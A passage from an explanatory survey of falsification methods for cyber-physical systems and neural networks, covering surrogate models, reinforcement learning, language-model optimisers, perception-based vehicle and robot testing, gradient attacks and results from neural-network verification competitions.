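where *x* is the state, *u* is the input, *f*<sub>*k*</sub> is whatever physics the engineer already knows, and *f*<sub>*θ*</sub> is a small neural network that learns the rest. FalConN then fits an ordinary formula to the network's predictions, built from arithmetic, exponentials, sines and cosines. A solver can differentiate such a formula exactly, so it can work out how a change in the input at each moment would change the score. It minimises a smoothed robustness value, and FalConN checks the resulting input on the real system with the exact one. After a failed attempt, it adds the new run to its data and trains the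 network again from scratch.

Kötz and colleagues tested FalConN on a magnet that a neural-network controller holds above a coil. Two of the requirements limit how long the magnet may take to settle after its target position changes. FalConN found violations of both in all ten attempts, after an average of 3.0 and 2.4 experiments on the real system. It found violations of a third requirement in six of ten attempts, with a limit of ten experiments per attempt. The researchers discarded any violation found when the solver had failed to converge, so an engineer who kept those violations would do a little better.

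The comparison with other tools may still favor FalConN. The competition's rules for this magnet require jumps in the target to be at least three seconds apart, or allow only three constant segments. FalConN could change the target at every time step, and its counterexamples to the settling requirements contain rapid changes. FalConN also can't yet handle systems that switch between modes, which rules out the car with a gearbox.

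FalCAuN models the system as a finite machine instead of with equations. For the car, it allows only three throttle settings (0, 50 and 100) and two brake settings (0 and 325), and places its control points two seconds apart. It also groups the outputs into a few categories bounded by the constants in the formula, such as speeds "below 120" and "above 120". It runs chosen sequences of inputs to learn a *Mealy machine*, a diagram of states in which each input produces an output and leads to another state. A model checker then looks for a path through the diagram that violates the requirement, and FalCAuN tries the inputs from any such path on the simulator.

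Even this coarse grid allows about 360 million drives in the first 20 seconds, but the checker can use the diagram to analyze them without running each one. An engineer can also reuse the diagram to check many requirements for the same system. But FalCAuN can't handle a time limit shorter than the gap between its control points, and it can be wrong about what happens within a gap. The competition's validator rejected some of its counterexamples for this reason.

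### Building the input step by step

The methods described so far choose all the inputs for a drive before simulating it. *Reinforcement learning* instead trains a program, called an agent, to choose each input after observing the effect of the last one. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early version, in which the agent sets the input for a short interval, observes the output, receives a reward and sets the next input. At the end of the drive, the tool checks the requirement, and the agent starts another drive using what it has learned.

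CRLFal rewards the agent according to how much the car's current behaviour contributes to a violation. It trains two networks: an *actor*, which chooses the pedal positions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from that choice. Training shifts the actor towards choices with high estimates. When the pedals change every five seconds, a 30-second drive supplies six rewards, whereas an ordinary optimiser would get one score. This may explain how CRLFal can train both networks in at most 100 simulations. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications through Causation-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use rewards of this kind to train controllers that satisfy their requirements.

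Step-by-step methods suit long runs in which the right input depends on how the system has responded so far. They need a simulator that can pause and accept a new input. If it can also return to a saved state, a search can branch from the middle of a promising run without repeating the beginning. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) use robot motion-planning algorithms to extend partial simulations, and test the idea on a car that avoids obstacles.

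### A language model as the optimiser

None of these algorithms uses the fact that one number is called "throttle" and another "brake". In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues introduced LLM-Falsifier, which replaces the optimiser in the shared loop with a language model. The model proposes one drive at a time, each requiring one simulation, and it proposes the first without any simulation results.

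The prompt for the speed limit contains the formula, the name of the output (speed) and a list of the ten input numbers, each with its range and a plain description, such as the throttle level at 0 seconds. A parser takes the signal names from the simulator's files. The prompt then lists up to ten recent drives in the order the model proposed them, each with its robustness value and the car's speed at each control point's time. It also gives the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness value, and the speed at that moment. The prompt ends with a request for a new drive that is likely to have a lower robustness value.

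When one time window sits inside another, the critical time can differ from the worst starting moment. One such requirement is that, at every moment from 0 to 10 seconds, a signal must be at or above zero at some point between 1 and 3 seconds later. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues plot an example in which the worst starting moment is at 2 seconds, but the score comes from the signal's value at 3 seconds. LLM-Falsifier reports 3 seconds as the critical time because lowering the signal there would lower the score.

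LLM-Falsifier, using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, made ten attempts at each of 21 requirements from the 2025 competition. Tools were ranked by how many attempts succeeded, then by the average number of simulations in the successful ones. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties. On six, the first simulation was a counterexample in every attempt. One of the six was the speed limit, for which the best competing tool, FReaK, needed 4.8 simulations on average. To save money, LLM-Falsifier was limited to 100 simulations per attempt, while the other tools had 1,500. The lower limit can't have inflated its first places, because all ten attempts succeeded on each of those 14 requirements, so the averages left out no long, failed searches.

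Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues argue that a purely numerical optimiser could hardly succeed on its first simulation, because it has no information yet. But ATheNA's handmade measures for all six requirements push the inputs towards the ends of their ranges, such as full throttle and no brake, so an optimiser that started with extreme inputs would have a fair chance of succeeding early on some of these requirements. FReaK also averaged one simulation on one of the six, which requires an aircraft to avoid the ground.

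They then removed parts of the prompt and repeated the tests with a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, to find out which parts helped. Given only numbered inputs and scores, the model needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit, and one attempt in ten failed. When the prompt also included the signal names and the formula, the average fell to 1.4 and every attempt succeeded, though the test doesn't show how much the names contributed alone. The same additions cut the average from 14.7 simulations to 1.0 for CC3, a requirement on the gaps in a line of five cars. They made results worse for CC5, another requirement on the same cars. The bare prompt succeeded in all ten attempts after an average of 12.0 simulations, while the fuller prompt succeeded in only five, after an average of 59.0.

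LLM-Falsifier found no violations of four requirements. Two were the gearbox requirements AT51 and AT54, where the score has plateaus. The others were a magnet requirement with a wider tolerance, which is harder to violate, and a requirement that a steam condenser's pressure stay within a narrow band. The lower limit of 100 simulations may have prevented some successes, but FReaK violated all four requirements in an average of under 50, so 100 is enough for a good search. On the basic magnet requirement, LLM-Falsifier succeeded once in ten attempts, after 97 simulations, while random sampling succeeded every time, after an average of 38.6. A language model can infer what to try from input names like "throttle" and "brake", but very little from the name of the condenser's input, which can vary only between 3.99 and 4.01.

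The 2026 competition included a second tool of this kind, GLLMPro, which uses the larger gpt-5 and asks it for several drives at once. On the track where the pedals can jump every five seconds, it found a violation of the speed limit on the first simulation in all ten trials. It also found violations of the gearbox requirements AT51 and AT54 in every trial, after averages of 36.4 and 161 simulations, but random sampling was faster on both. So far, language models have shown no particular skill at violating gearbox requirements.

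A language model is also slow for an optimiser. With gpt-5-mini, each step on the transmission benchmark took about 82 seconds. That delay matters little if a simulation takes an hour, but if a simulation takes a second, a numerical search could try dozens of drives in the same time.

### Could the model have seen the benchmarks before?

The transmission benchmark has been public for about a decade, and the competition's reports and models are online. The reports include a table in which ATheNA's team describes its handmade measures and explains in words how to violate each requirement. For the speed limit, the team recommends keeping the throttle high and the brake low. A language model could have been trained on all this, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues do not mention the possibility among their limitations.

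The ablation can't show whether a model is reasoning about a car or recognising a familiar benchmark, because the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed" would help with both. For the speed limit, at least, a model doesn't need to remember the benchmark. The open model gpt-oss-20b, whose reasoning was readable, wrote "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed", which is common knowledge about cars. On one magnet requirement, NNx, gpt-5-nano succeeded on the first simulation even with the bare prompt, which gave it no names to recognise.

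The failures also suggest that LLM-Falsifier wasn't simply recalling published answers. It did badly on AT51, AT54, the magnet and the condenser, although the published table has recipes for all of them. On AT6a, for which the table suggests an average throttle of about 45, it needed 3.3 simulations on average, which looks more like adjusting to feedback than copying a known answer. But the model could still have remembered part of a recipe, or the recipes for only some requirements.

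It would take little work to test directly whether familiarity helps the model. One could reverse the throttle so that 0 means fully open, say so in the prompt, and see whether the model still succeeds on its first try. Unpublished simulators would be another test. The competition already has five synthetic models whose signals have no everyday meaning, but they appear only in the track that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues left out. Until someone runs such tests, familiarity could account for some of the gain on the harder requirements. Common sense about cars is enough to explain the gain on the easiest ones, and it should help less with an unfamiliar machine and cryptic signal names.

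## What changes when the controller or its perception is learned?

The searches described so far work much the same when the controller is a neural network, because they need only a simulator that accepts numbers and returns signals. The magnet benchmark already has such a controller. Adding a camera changes the problem much more. If a car brakes whenever a network finds an obstacle in an image, a tester has to consider every image the camera might produce.

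In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) count the possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, so there are 256<sup>1,800,000</sup> images, a number with more than four million digits. Nearly all of them look like static, so an optimiser that changed pixels freely would mostly generate images that no real road scene could produce.

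The requirement is also hard to write. "Speed below 120" compares a signal with a constant, but "the network detects every pedestrian" needs a formula that determines which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, which is why engineers train a network instead. They can avoid the problem by writing the requirement for the whole vehicle, such as that the car must always stay at least 2.5 metres from any pedestrian. A simulator can compute that distance exactly, and a missed detection then counts as a failure only if the car gets too close.

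### Searching the network only where it matters

Even when the requirement covers the whole vehicle, the system still takes images as input. *Compositional falsification*, the method of Dreossi and colleagues, keeps these images out of most of the search. Their main example is an emergency braking system in a car approaching a stationary vehicle, starting at up to 40 miles per hour and up to 60 metres away. Radar measures the gap within 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and an image classifier for an early warning. The requirement is that the gap never reaches zero.

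The first step is to replace the classifier with an imaginary one that is always right. The only inputs left are the starting speed and gap, so the falsification tool Breach can map which combinations end in a crash. The network's errors do not cause these crashes, because they happen even with perfect perception.

Next, they repeat the exercise with a classifier that is always wrong. *U*<sup>+</sup> is the set of starting conditions that are safe with perfect perception, and *U*<sup>−</sup> is the set that are safe with the worst perception. The conditions in *U*<sup>+</sup> but not in *U*<sup>−</sup> form the *region of uncertainty*, where the classifier's output can determine whether the car crashes.

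The researchers tested the real network only after this, without simulating the car. They described each picture with three numbers: the sideways position of the vehicle ahead, its distance, and the brightness of the image. A program turned these numbers into a picture of a car on a desert highway. The researchers spread 1,000 samples evenly over the space of these three numbers and ran AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, on the pictures. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, between the two lanes.

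The last step is to simulate the complete system from starting conditions in the region of uncertainty, using pictures that the network is likely to misclassify. At 25 miles per hour and 40 metres, with a dim picture of a car in mid-road, the robustness value was −24.60. The robustness value for this requirement is the smallest gap, so the simulated car apparently continued well past the point of contact. Other candidates were harmless, such as a start at 28 miles per hour and 50 metres, which had a robustness value of 9.93.

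A further comparison links the crashes to the classifier. Starting at 27 miles per hour and 45 metres, the car crashed with a score of −23.86. When the researchers moved the vehicle in the picture to the right, where AlexNet was likely to recognise it, the same starting conditions gave a score of 9.09. A newer network, Inception-v3, missed a car about 5 metres away. A test of the network alone would have counted this as a failure, but it did not affect the outcome because the braking system does not use the classifier at that range.

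Every counterexample comes from the complete model with the real network, so the imaginary classifiers can't create a false one, but they can cause the search to miss a real one. The two extremes bracket the real system only if an extra correct detection never makes the driving worse. A classifier that alternates between right and wrong might make the car brake and release in a way that neither extreme produces, and the resulting crash could start outside the region of uncertainty. The three numbers also don't describe rain, bends or other traffic.

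### Describing traffic as a program

A few independent ranges are enough to describe one car on a straight road. At a junction, the positions depend on each other, because cars belong in lanes and pedestrians start from the kerb. Scenic is a programming language for describing such scenes. A program specifies the objects, the constraints between them and a probability distribution for whatever may vary. A companion toolkit, VerifAI, samples scenes from the program, runs each in a simulator and checks whether the requirement holds. It can sample at random or have an optimiser choose new scenes using earlier results.

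*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) lists four levels of detail for driving scenarios: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A Scenic program that gives parameter ranges is close to a logical scenario, and each scene sampled from it is a concrete scenario that a simulator can run.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) wrote a ten-line Scenic program describing a scenario in which a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The pedestrian sets off after 7 to 15 seconds, walks 4 to 7 metres before stopping, and hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds, with each value drawn uniformly from its range. The centres of the car and the pedestrian always had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system that uses neural networks to detect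 obstacles.

VerifAI drew 1,294 tests at random from the program, and about 2% violated the requirement. Although no optimiser guided the search, the robustness values were still useful afterwards for separating tests that passed by a wide margin from those that nearly failed.

### From the simulator to the test track

Fremont and colleagues then repeated seven of the simulated tests with a real car at a test site in Concord, California. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. About eight people spent half a day setting up and another half-day running the tests, so it was important to choose the tests well.

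| Result in simulation | Tests chosen | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the top row, the car hit the dummy. The simulator therefore picked out tests much more dangerous than the others, although the eight runs repeat only two tests. The simulator did not predict individual runs well. One test had a smallest distance of 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres in its first run on the track. In another, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs.

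Some of this variation came from the equipment. The platform could not start itself at a set time, so a person triggered it when a countdown ended. To remove that source of error, the team simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the timings recorded on the track. They then measured the worst mismatch between the car's paths, counting an error of one metre or one second as 1. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11, while repeated simulations differed by 1 to 4. The team concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

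Replaying the logs gave likely causes for the six unsafe runs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, its planner switched between yielding and overtaking. A search for misclassified images would have been unlikely to find those four failures, because they did not come from perception.

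### Crashes that the car could have avoided

When a search also controls the other vehicles, it can usually produce a crash by making one of them swerve into the car under test. Such a crash violates "never collide", but engineers learn little from it. In *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020) used a stricter notion of failure by translating Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for who is at fault in traffic, into STL.

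The rules define a minimum safe distance to the car in front. It is usually written as

*vt* + ½*at*<sup>2</sup> + (*v* + *at*)<sup>2</sup>/(2*b*) − *w*<sup>2</sup>/(2*B*),

or zero if that is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the car under test, *w* is the speed of the car in front and *t* is the reaction time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at *a* during the reaction time and then brakes at *b*, while the front car brakes at *B* throughout. With both cars at 20 metres per second, a reaction time of 1 second, and *a*, *b* and *B* equal to 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 56.5 metres.

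A similar rule covers sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous when both distances are too short. The car under test must then limit its acceleration during the reaction time and brake at the required rate afterwards. If it does so and another vehicle still hits it, it has not violated the specification, so the search continues. The search therefore returns only crashes and near misses in which the car under test responded wrongly.

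*Adaptive stress testing* deals with the same problem by looking for the most likely failure. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues used it on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A reinforcement-learning agent controls disturbances, such as sensor errors and the movements of other traffic, while the system under test responds as usual. At each step, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. At the end, it receives a bonus if the system failed, or a penalty that grows with how far the system was from failing. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among sequences that cause a failure, the total reward is highest for the most likely one.

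Suppose a distance sensor has normally distributed errors, and two sequences of four readings both lead to a crash. The first has one error of four standard deviations and three perfect readings, and the second has four errors of one standard deviation each. An error of *z* standard deviations contributes −*z*<sup>2</sup>/2 to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant, so the totals are −8 and −2. The second sequence is about 400 times as likely, so the agent will favor it.

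The agent's preference is only as reliable as the probabilities it is based on. If the errors tend to occur together, as they might in fog, an agent that treats them as independent would rank the failures wrongly. Finding the most likely failure also doesn't show how often the system fails, because many rarer failures may together pose a greater risk.

### Robots that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the apple" and outputs movements for a robot. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) searched for scenes in which four such models fail to pick up an object. They varied which of seven objects was on the table, where it was and which way it faced. They ran each search ten times, with 200 simulated scenes per run.

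Their searches use the outcomes so far to choose the next scene. A *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, estimates the probability *p* that a candidate scene will cause a failure. The program also computes *d*, the scene's distance from those already tried, on a scale from 0 to 1. One version of the search runs the candidate with the highest value of *αp* + (1 − *α*)*d*, where *α* rises from near 0 to 0.85. Suppose one candidate has *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.2, and another has *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.9. At the 50th scene, *α* is 0.25 and the search chooses the second candidate, which is farther from the scenes already tried. By the 170th, *α* is 0.85 and it chooses the first, which is more likely to cause a failure. A simpler version considers only the candidates that the forest predicts will cause a failure and runs the one with the highest *d*.

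NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.6 failed in 35.6% of random scenes, and the simpler version of the search raised this to 65.3%. The best guided search raised the failure rate from 36.7% to 60.0% for EO-1 and from 54.0% to 73.7% for π<sub>0</sub>. OpenVLA failed in over 95% of random scenes, so a search was hardly necessary to find failures. Choosing scenes only for their unfamiliarity did barely better than random sampling, which suggests that the gain came from predicting failures.

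Kanwal and colleagues describe the GR00T result as a drop in the success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%. Only the selection of scenes changed, not the robot's ability. The lower success rate shows that failures cluster where a program can learn to find them, but it doesn't estimate how often the robot would fail in use.

In this study, a run fails if the robot does not grasp and lift the object, regardless of anything it knocks over on the way. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checks formal properties of what happens along the way. It tested seven robot policies on 90 simulated tasks, with 50 runs per task. The properties are written in a temporal logic that uses true-or-false facts instead of numerical signals. One requires that once the robot grasps an object, the grasp stays stable until release. On one set of tasks, the more successful policies violated fewer properties per opportunity.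 On the more complex set, they tended to violate more, though with only five policies the correlation was not statistically significant.

In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) monitored similar properties, such as closing a jar before lifting it, in 1,000 fixed scenarios. Among policies trained on their demonstrations, 6% to 21% of successful runs violated the specification. Policies without that training appeared safe 78% to 83% of the time, but largely because they often didn't touch the objects. When they did, they violated the specification 30% to 54% of the time. Results on a physical robot arm agreed only partly with the simulations.

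Both projects check formal properties, but neither searches for scenes that violate them. Their monitors also depend on facts that the simulator supplies, such as exact positions and contacts. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that temporal logic needs a *labelling function*, which determines which facts are true in each state. On a real robot, that function has to work from noisy sensors, so the monitor is also subject to perception errors.

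A learned judge, such as a model that scores a video of the run, removes the need to write the labelling function by hand. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that verdicts tend to be less trustworthy when they are more frequent and take fewer resources to produce. This is a particular problem for a search for low scores, which will also find good runs that the judge wrongly scored low.

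Combining a formal monitor with a guided search should be fairly easy, at least in simulation. The random forest in *FATE-VLA* learns from pass-or-fail results, so it could use a monitor's verdict in place of the grasp-and-lift label. The search would then look for scenes in which the robot lifts the jar before closing it, even if it completes the task.

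## How are properties of a neural network tested on its own?

The vehicle searches mostly didn't use requirements on the network itself, because no formula determines which pixels contain a pedestrian. Engineers can still state some useful requirements on a network alone. Most have the form "for every input *x* in a region *X*, the output *f*(*x*) must lie in a region *Y*." A counterexample is an input in *X* whose output falls outside *Y*. Checking one candidate takes a single run of the network and no simulator.

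### Two kinds of region

*Local robustness* requires that small changes to a particular image do not change the class the network assigns to it. (This differs from the robustness value of an STL formula.) *X* contains every image whose colour values are all within a small distance *ε* of the original's, and *Y* contains every output in which the original class has the highest score. The property is a metamorphic relation between the original image and an altered copy, so nobody has to label the copies. It only covers images close to one original, and a network that satisfies it for one photograph may violate it for another.

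The second example covers a much larger region. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid another. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds. It scores five advisories, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying in nearly the opposite direction, and both aircraft are fast.

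### Following the gradient to a violation

As with STL, the search minimises a margin that falls below zero when the network violates the property. For local robustness, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. For the head-on rule, it is the score of "clear of conflict" minus the lowest other score.

Unlike most car simulators, a neural network lets the search use the *gradient*, which describes how a slight change in each input would change the margin. A program calculates it with the same method that training uses to adjust the network's weights. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) repeatedly moves the input in the direction that lowers the margin, and pulls it back whenever it leaves *X*.

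Suppose a picture has only two pixels, *a* and *b*, and the network's margin is

*m* = 0.5 − max(0, 2*b* − *a*).

The max(0, …) term is a single artificial neuron of the most common type, which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The original picture is (0.5, 0.4), so *m* = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and the network classifies it correctly. Each pixel may change by up to 0.1.

Near this picture, the gradient is (1, −2), so raising *a* raises the margin and raising *b* lowers it twice as fast. The usual version of PGD for this kind of region uses only the signs of the gradient, so it lowers *a* and raises *b* by the same amount. With a step of 0.06, the picture becomes (0.44, 0.46) and the margin falls to 0.02. A second step would give (0.38, 0.52), which is outside *X*, so PGD moves each pixel back to the nearest allowed value. The result is (0.40, 0.50), where the margin is −0.1, so the network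 gives the wrong class and this picture is a counterexample.

PGD can also get stuck. If the original picture is (0.9, 0.4) and each pixel may change by 0.3, the neuron's input is −0.1 and its output is zero. Slight changes to the picture don't affect the margin, so the gradient is zero and the attack doesn't move. It misses the allowed picture (0.6, 0.7), which has a margin of −0.3. The plateaus in the gearbox requirements cause the same difficulty. Testers reduce it by restarting PGD from many random points in *X*.

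### Rewriting other properties for the same attacks

PGD and similar attacks are designed to change the class a network assigns to an image. LESS Lab, a software-testing group at the University of Virginia, describes them as falsifiers for local robustness that cannot handle most other properties directly. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, by lab members Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, presents a method for rewriting the property and the network so that the attacks can test other properties too. Their tool is called DNNF.

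DNNV's *Property Reduction*, the documentation for a companion tool, gives the example of DroNet, a network that steers a small drone. DroNet takes a greyscale image and predicts a steering angle *s* and a probability *p* that the drone is about to hit something. The property requires *s* to stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead if *p* is at most 0.1. The network can violate this property by steering too far left or too far right, so the reduction treats these as separate problems.

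For the first, one could add two neurons after DroNet's outputs, max(0, *p* − 0.1) and max(0, 5 − *s*), and sum them. The sum is zero only when *p* is at most 0.1 and *s* is at least 5, which is a violation unless *s* is exactly 5 degrees. Suppose an image is in "class 0" when the sum is positive and "class 1" otherwise. The property then requires every image to be in class 0, so an attack designed to change an image's class can search for a violation of the steering rule.

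A rewritten property can still be hard to falsify. With *p* = 0.3 and *s* = 2, the two neurons output 0.2 and 3, so the angle dominates the sum, much as engine speed dominated vehicle speed in the transmission benchmark. The DroNet property also covers every 200-by-200 image, so a counterexample may look like static that no camera would record.

DNNF can also handle properties that compare an output with an input, according to its entry in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021). The falsification tool NNFal uses DNNF to attack its surrogate network. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* lists PGD and three other attacks among its options.

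### Searching without the gradient

In *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021), Das, Mohalik and colleagues describe FFN, a tool that does not use gradients because they are undefined at some inputs, such as the point where a neuron switches on. FFN uses the property to choose one output to push up or down. It then samples the input region at random, keeps the best samples, and shrinks the region around them.

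In the paper's example, a network has two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> between 4 and 6 and *x*<sub>2</sub> between 1 and 5. Its output must stay below 15, so FFN searches for inputs that maximise the output. The first three samples, (4, 2), (6, 4) and (5, 4), give 8, 14 and 13. FFN keeps (6, 4) and randomly picks one input, *x*<sub>1</sub>, to restrict. It raises the lower limit on *x*<sub>1</sub> to exclude the two worse samples, which in this run leaves only *x*<sub>1</sub> = 6. The next sample, (6, 5), gives 16, which violates the property.

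Shrinking makes the search fast, but it can discard the part of the region that contains the violation. FFN's objective can also steer the search away from violations. For the head-on rule, FFN minimises the score of "clear of conflict" and ignores the scores of the other four advisories. Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 0.10 on one input, where the lowest other score is 0.05, and 0.30 on another input, where the lowest other score is 0.40. Only the second input violates the rule, but the search favours the first. FFN would still detect the violation if it sampled the second input, because it checks the full property on every sample. Minimising the margin would have avoided this problem.

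FFN nevertheless found a counterexample in every ACAS Xu case where NNENUM, a tool that can also prove properties, reported a violation. In one case, FFN took half a second, NNENUM took 50 seconds and another verifier took 6 seconds. The timing comparison includes only cases where FFN succeeded in more than 90 of 100 runs, which favours FFN. Verifiers have also become much faster, so speed is no longer a strong reason to use a tool that can only falsify on networks this small. In results that Ladner and colleagues published for the 2026 verification competition, the winning tool, running on a graphics processor, took between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds on several violated ACAS Xu properties and about 2 seconds on many of the proofs.

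### How verifiers combine attacks with proofs

Many verifiers begin with an attack, because finding a counterexample immediately shows that the property is false. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, NNV, which first tries a fixed number of samples. If none violates the property, NNV attempts a rough proof and then more precise ones.

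The proof stage calculates limits on the output for the whole region at once. In the two-pixel example, with changes of up to 0.1, 2*b* − *a* lies between 0 and 0.6, so the margin lies between −0.1 and 0.5. Because that range includes negative values, the verifier can't prove the property. This is the right result, since a counterexample exists. If each pixel may change by only 0.05, 2*b* − *a* is at most 0.45 and the margin is at least 0.05, which proves the property for the infinitely many pictures in the region.

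In a large network, the calculated limits are usually much wider than the true range, because the calculation doesn't track which neurons can be active together. A verifier can split the problem, for example by cutting the input region in half, and calculate new limits for each part. This method, called *branch and bound*, can prove properties that the first calculation couldn't, and can also reveal violations that the attack missed. The number of parts can grow very quickly, so many attempts run out of time.

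The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 59% of instances, found violations in 35%, and gave no correct answer for the other 6%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, ran PGD, then a quick bound calculation, and then an optimised one that gives tighter bounds. It did not split the problem. The table compares the two tools on five of the 24 benchmarks and overall.

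| Benchmark | Instances | Winner: violated | Winner: proved | Winner: no correct answer | SuperSimple: violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 47 | 139 | 0 | 38 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 1,080 | 662 | 418 | 0 | 662 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 200 | 33 | 127 | 40 | 33 |
| SoundnessBench (hidden violations) | 60 | 45 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 0 | 123 | 77 | 0 |
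| Whole main track | 3,373 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 209 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as the winner, but only 27% as many proofs. Many of those violations were on safeNLP, where it found every one. On the remaining benchmarks, it found 345 violations, compared with the winner's 520. It missed nine violations on ACAS Xu, whose networks have only five inputs, so even for a small network, a failed gradient attack is weak evidence that a property holds. It found none on SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples where PGD is unlikely to find them.

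The 35% violation rate is weak evidence of how often networks fail in general, because researchers chose the instances to challenge verifiers. More than half of the violations the winner found came from SafeNLP. Its regions are boxes in a 30-dimensional space that represents sentence meanings, and a violating point may not correspond to any sentence.

Data behind another benchmark in the competition better show what happens on ordinary images. Its proposer tested α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six classifiers trained to be locally robust, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. One of these networks classified 83.5% of the images correctly. When each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, the verifier proved local robustness for this network on 66.0% of all the images and ran out of time on 6.6%. It found counterexamples for the remaining correctly classified images, about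 11% of the total.

Whether a proof is feasible depends on more than the network's size. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these properties allow changes to only a few pixels. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters but accounted for 77 of the winner's 209 failures. They use operations that are harder to bound than the simple neurons in VGGNet-16.

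### Wrong proofs and disputed counterexamples

A tool scores 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, the tool that reported a violation must produce a counterexample that works. A wrong proof can therefore go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample, which makes falsification useful for testing the verifiers.

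A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of the vision-transformer benchmark, 77 more than the overall winner. But the benchmark's designers had removed images for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, so a tool that always answered "proved" might have received the same full score. ACT may well be right about all 200, but it lost points for ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. To catch false proofs, SoundnessBench includes properties that its designers know to be false. The winner gave one incorrect answer there, and another verifier, NeuralSAT, gave eight.

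Counterexamples can also be uncertain when the output is close to the violation threshold. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded their calculations differently. For 2026, the organisers fixed the software versions used for checking and required the input to lie exactly inside *X*. A tool still received full points for a counterexample whose output missed the threshold by at most 0.0001, but the organisers could not use that counterexample to declare another tool's proof wrong.

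These checks are automatic, so a tool's score doesn't depend on anyone trusting its code. Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model, wrote most of the second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, over two months. Vibecheck solved 3,108 instances to the winner's 3,164, with no recorded incorrect results in the main track.

### Does activating more neurons find more faults?

Attacks and proofs both need a property. *Coverage-guided testing* starts instead by measuring how much of the network the tests have exercised. The idea comes from ordinary software, where programmers measure what share of a program's lines their tests have run, because a line that no test has run could contain any bug.

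Coverage testing for neural networks began with DeepXplore in 2017. Its *neuron coverage* is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. DeepXplore changed inputs to increase this coverage and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. The disagreement served as the oracle, so the new inputs needed no labels.

Neuron coverage rises very quickly. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100%. This is plausible, because if a neuron is active on one input in five, the chance that none of 25 independent inputs activates it is 0.8<sup>25</sup>, or about 0.4%. In the two-pixel example, the original picture already activates the only neuron, so coverage is 100% before the search has found the violation. Running a line of code once doesn't show that it works for every input,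 and activating a neuron once shows even less, because its effect depends much more on its exact value and on the values of the other neurons.

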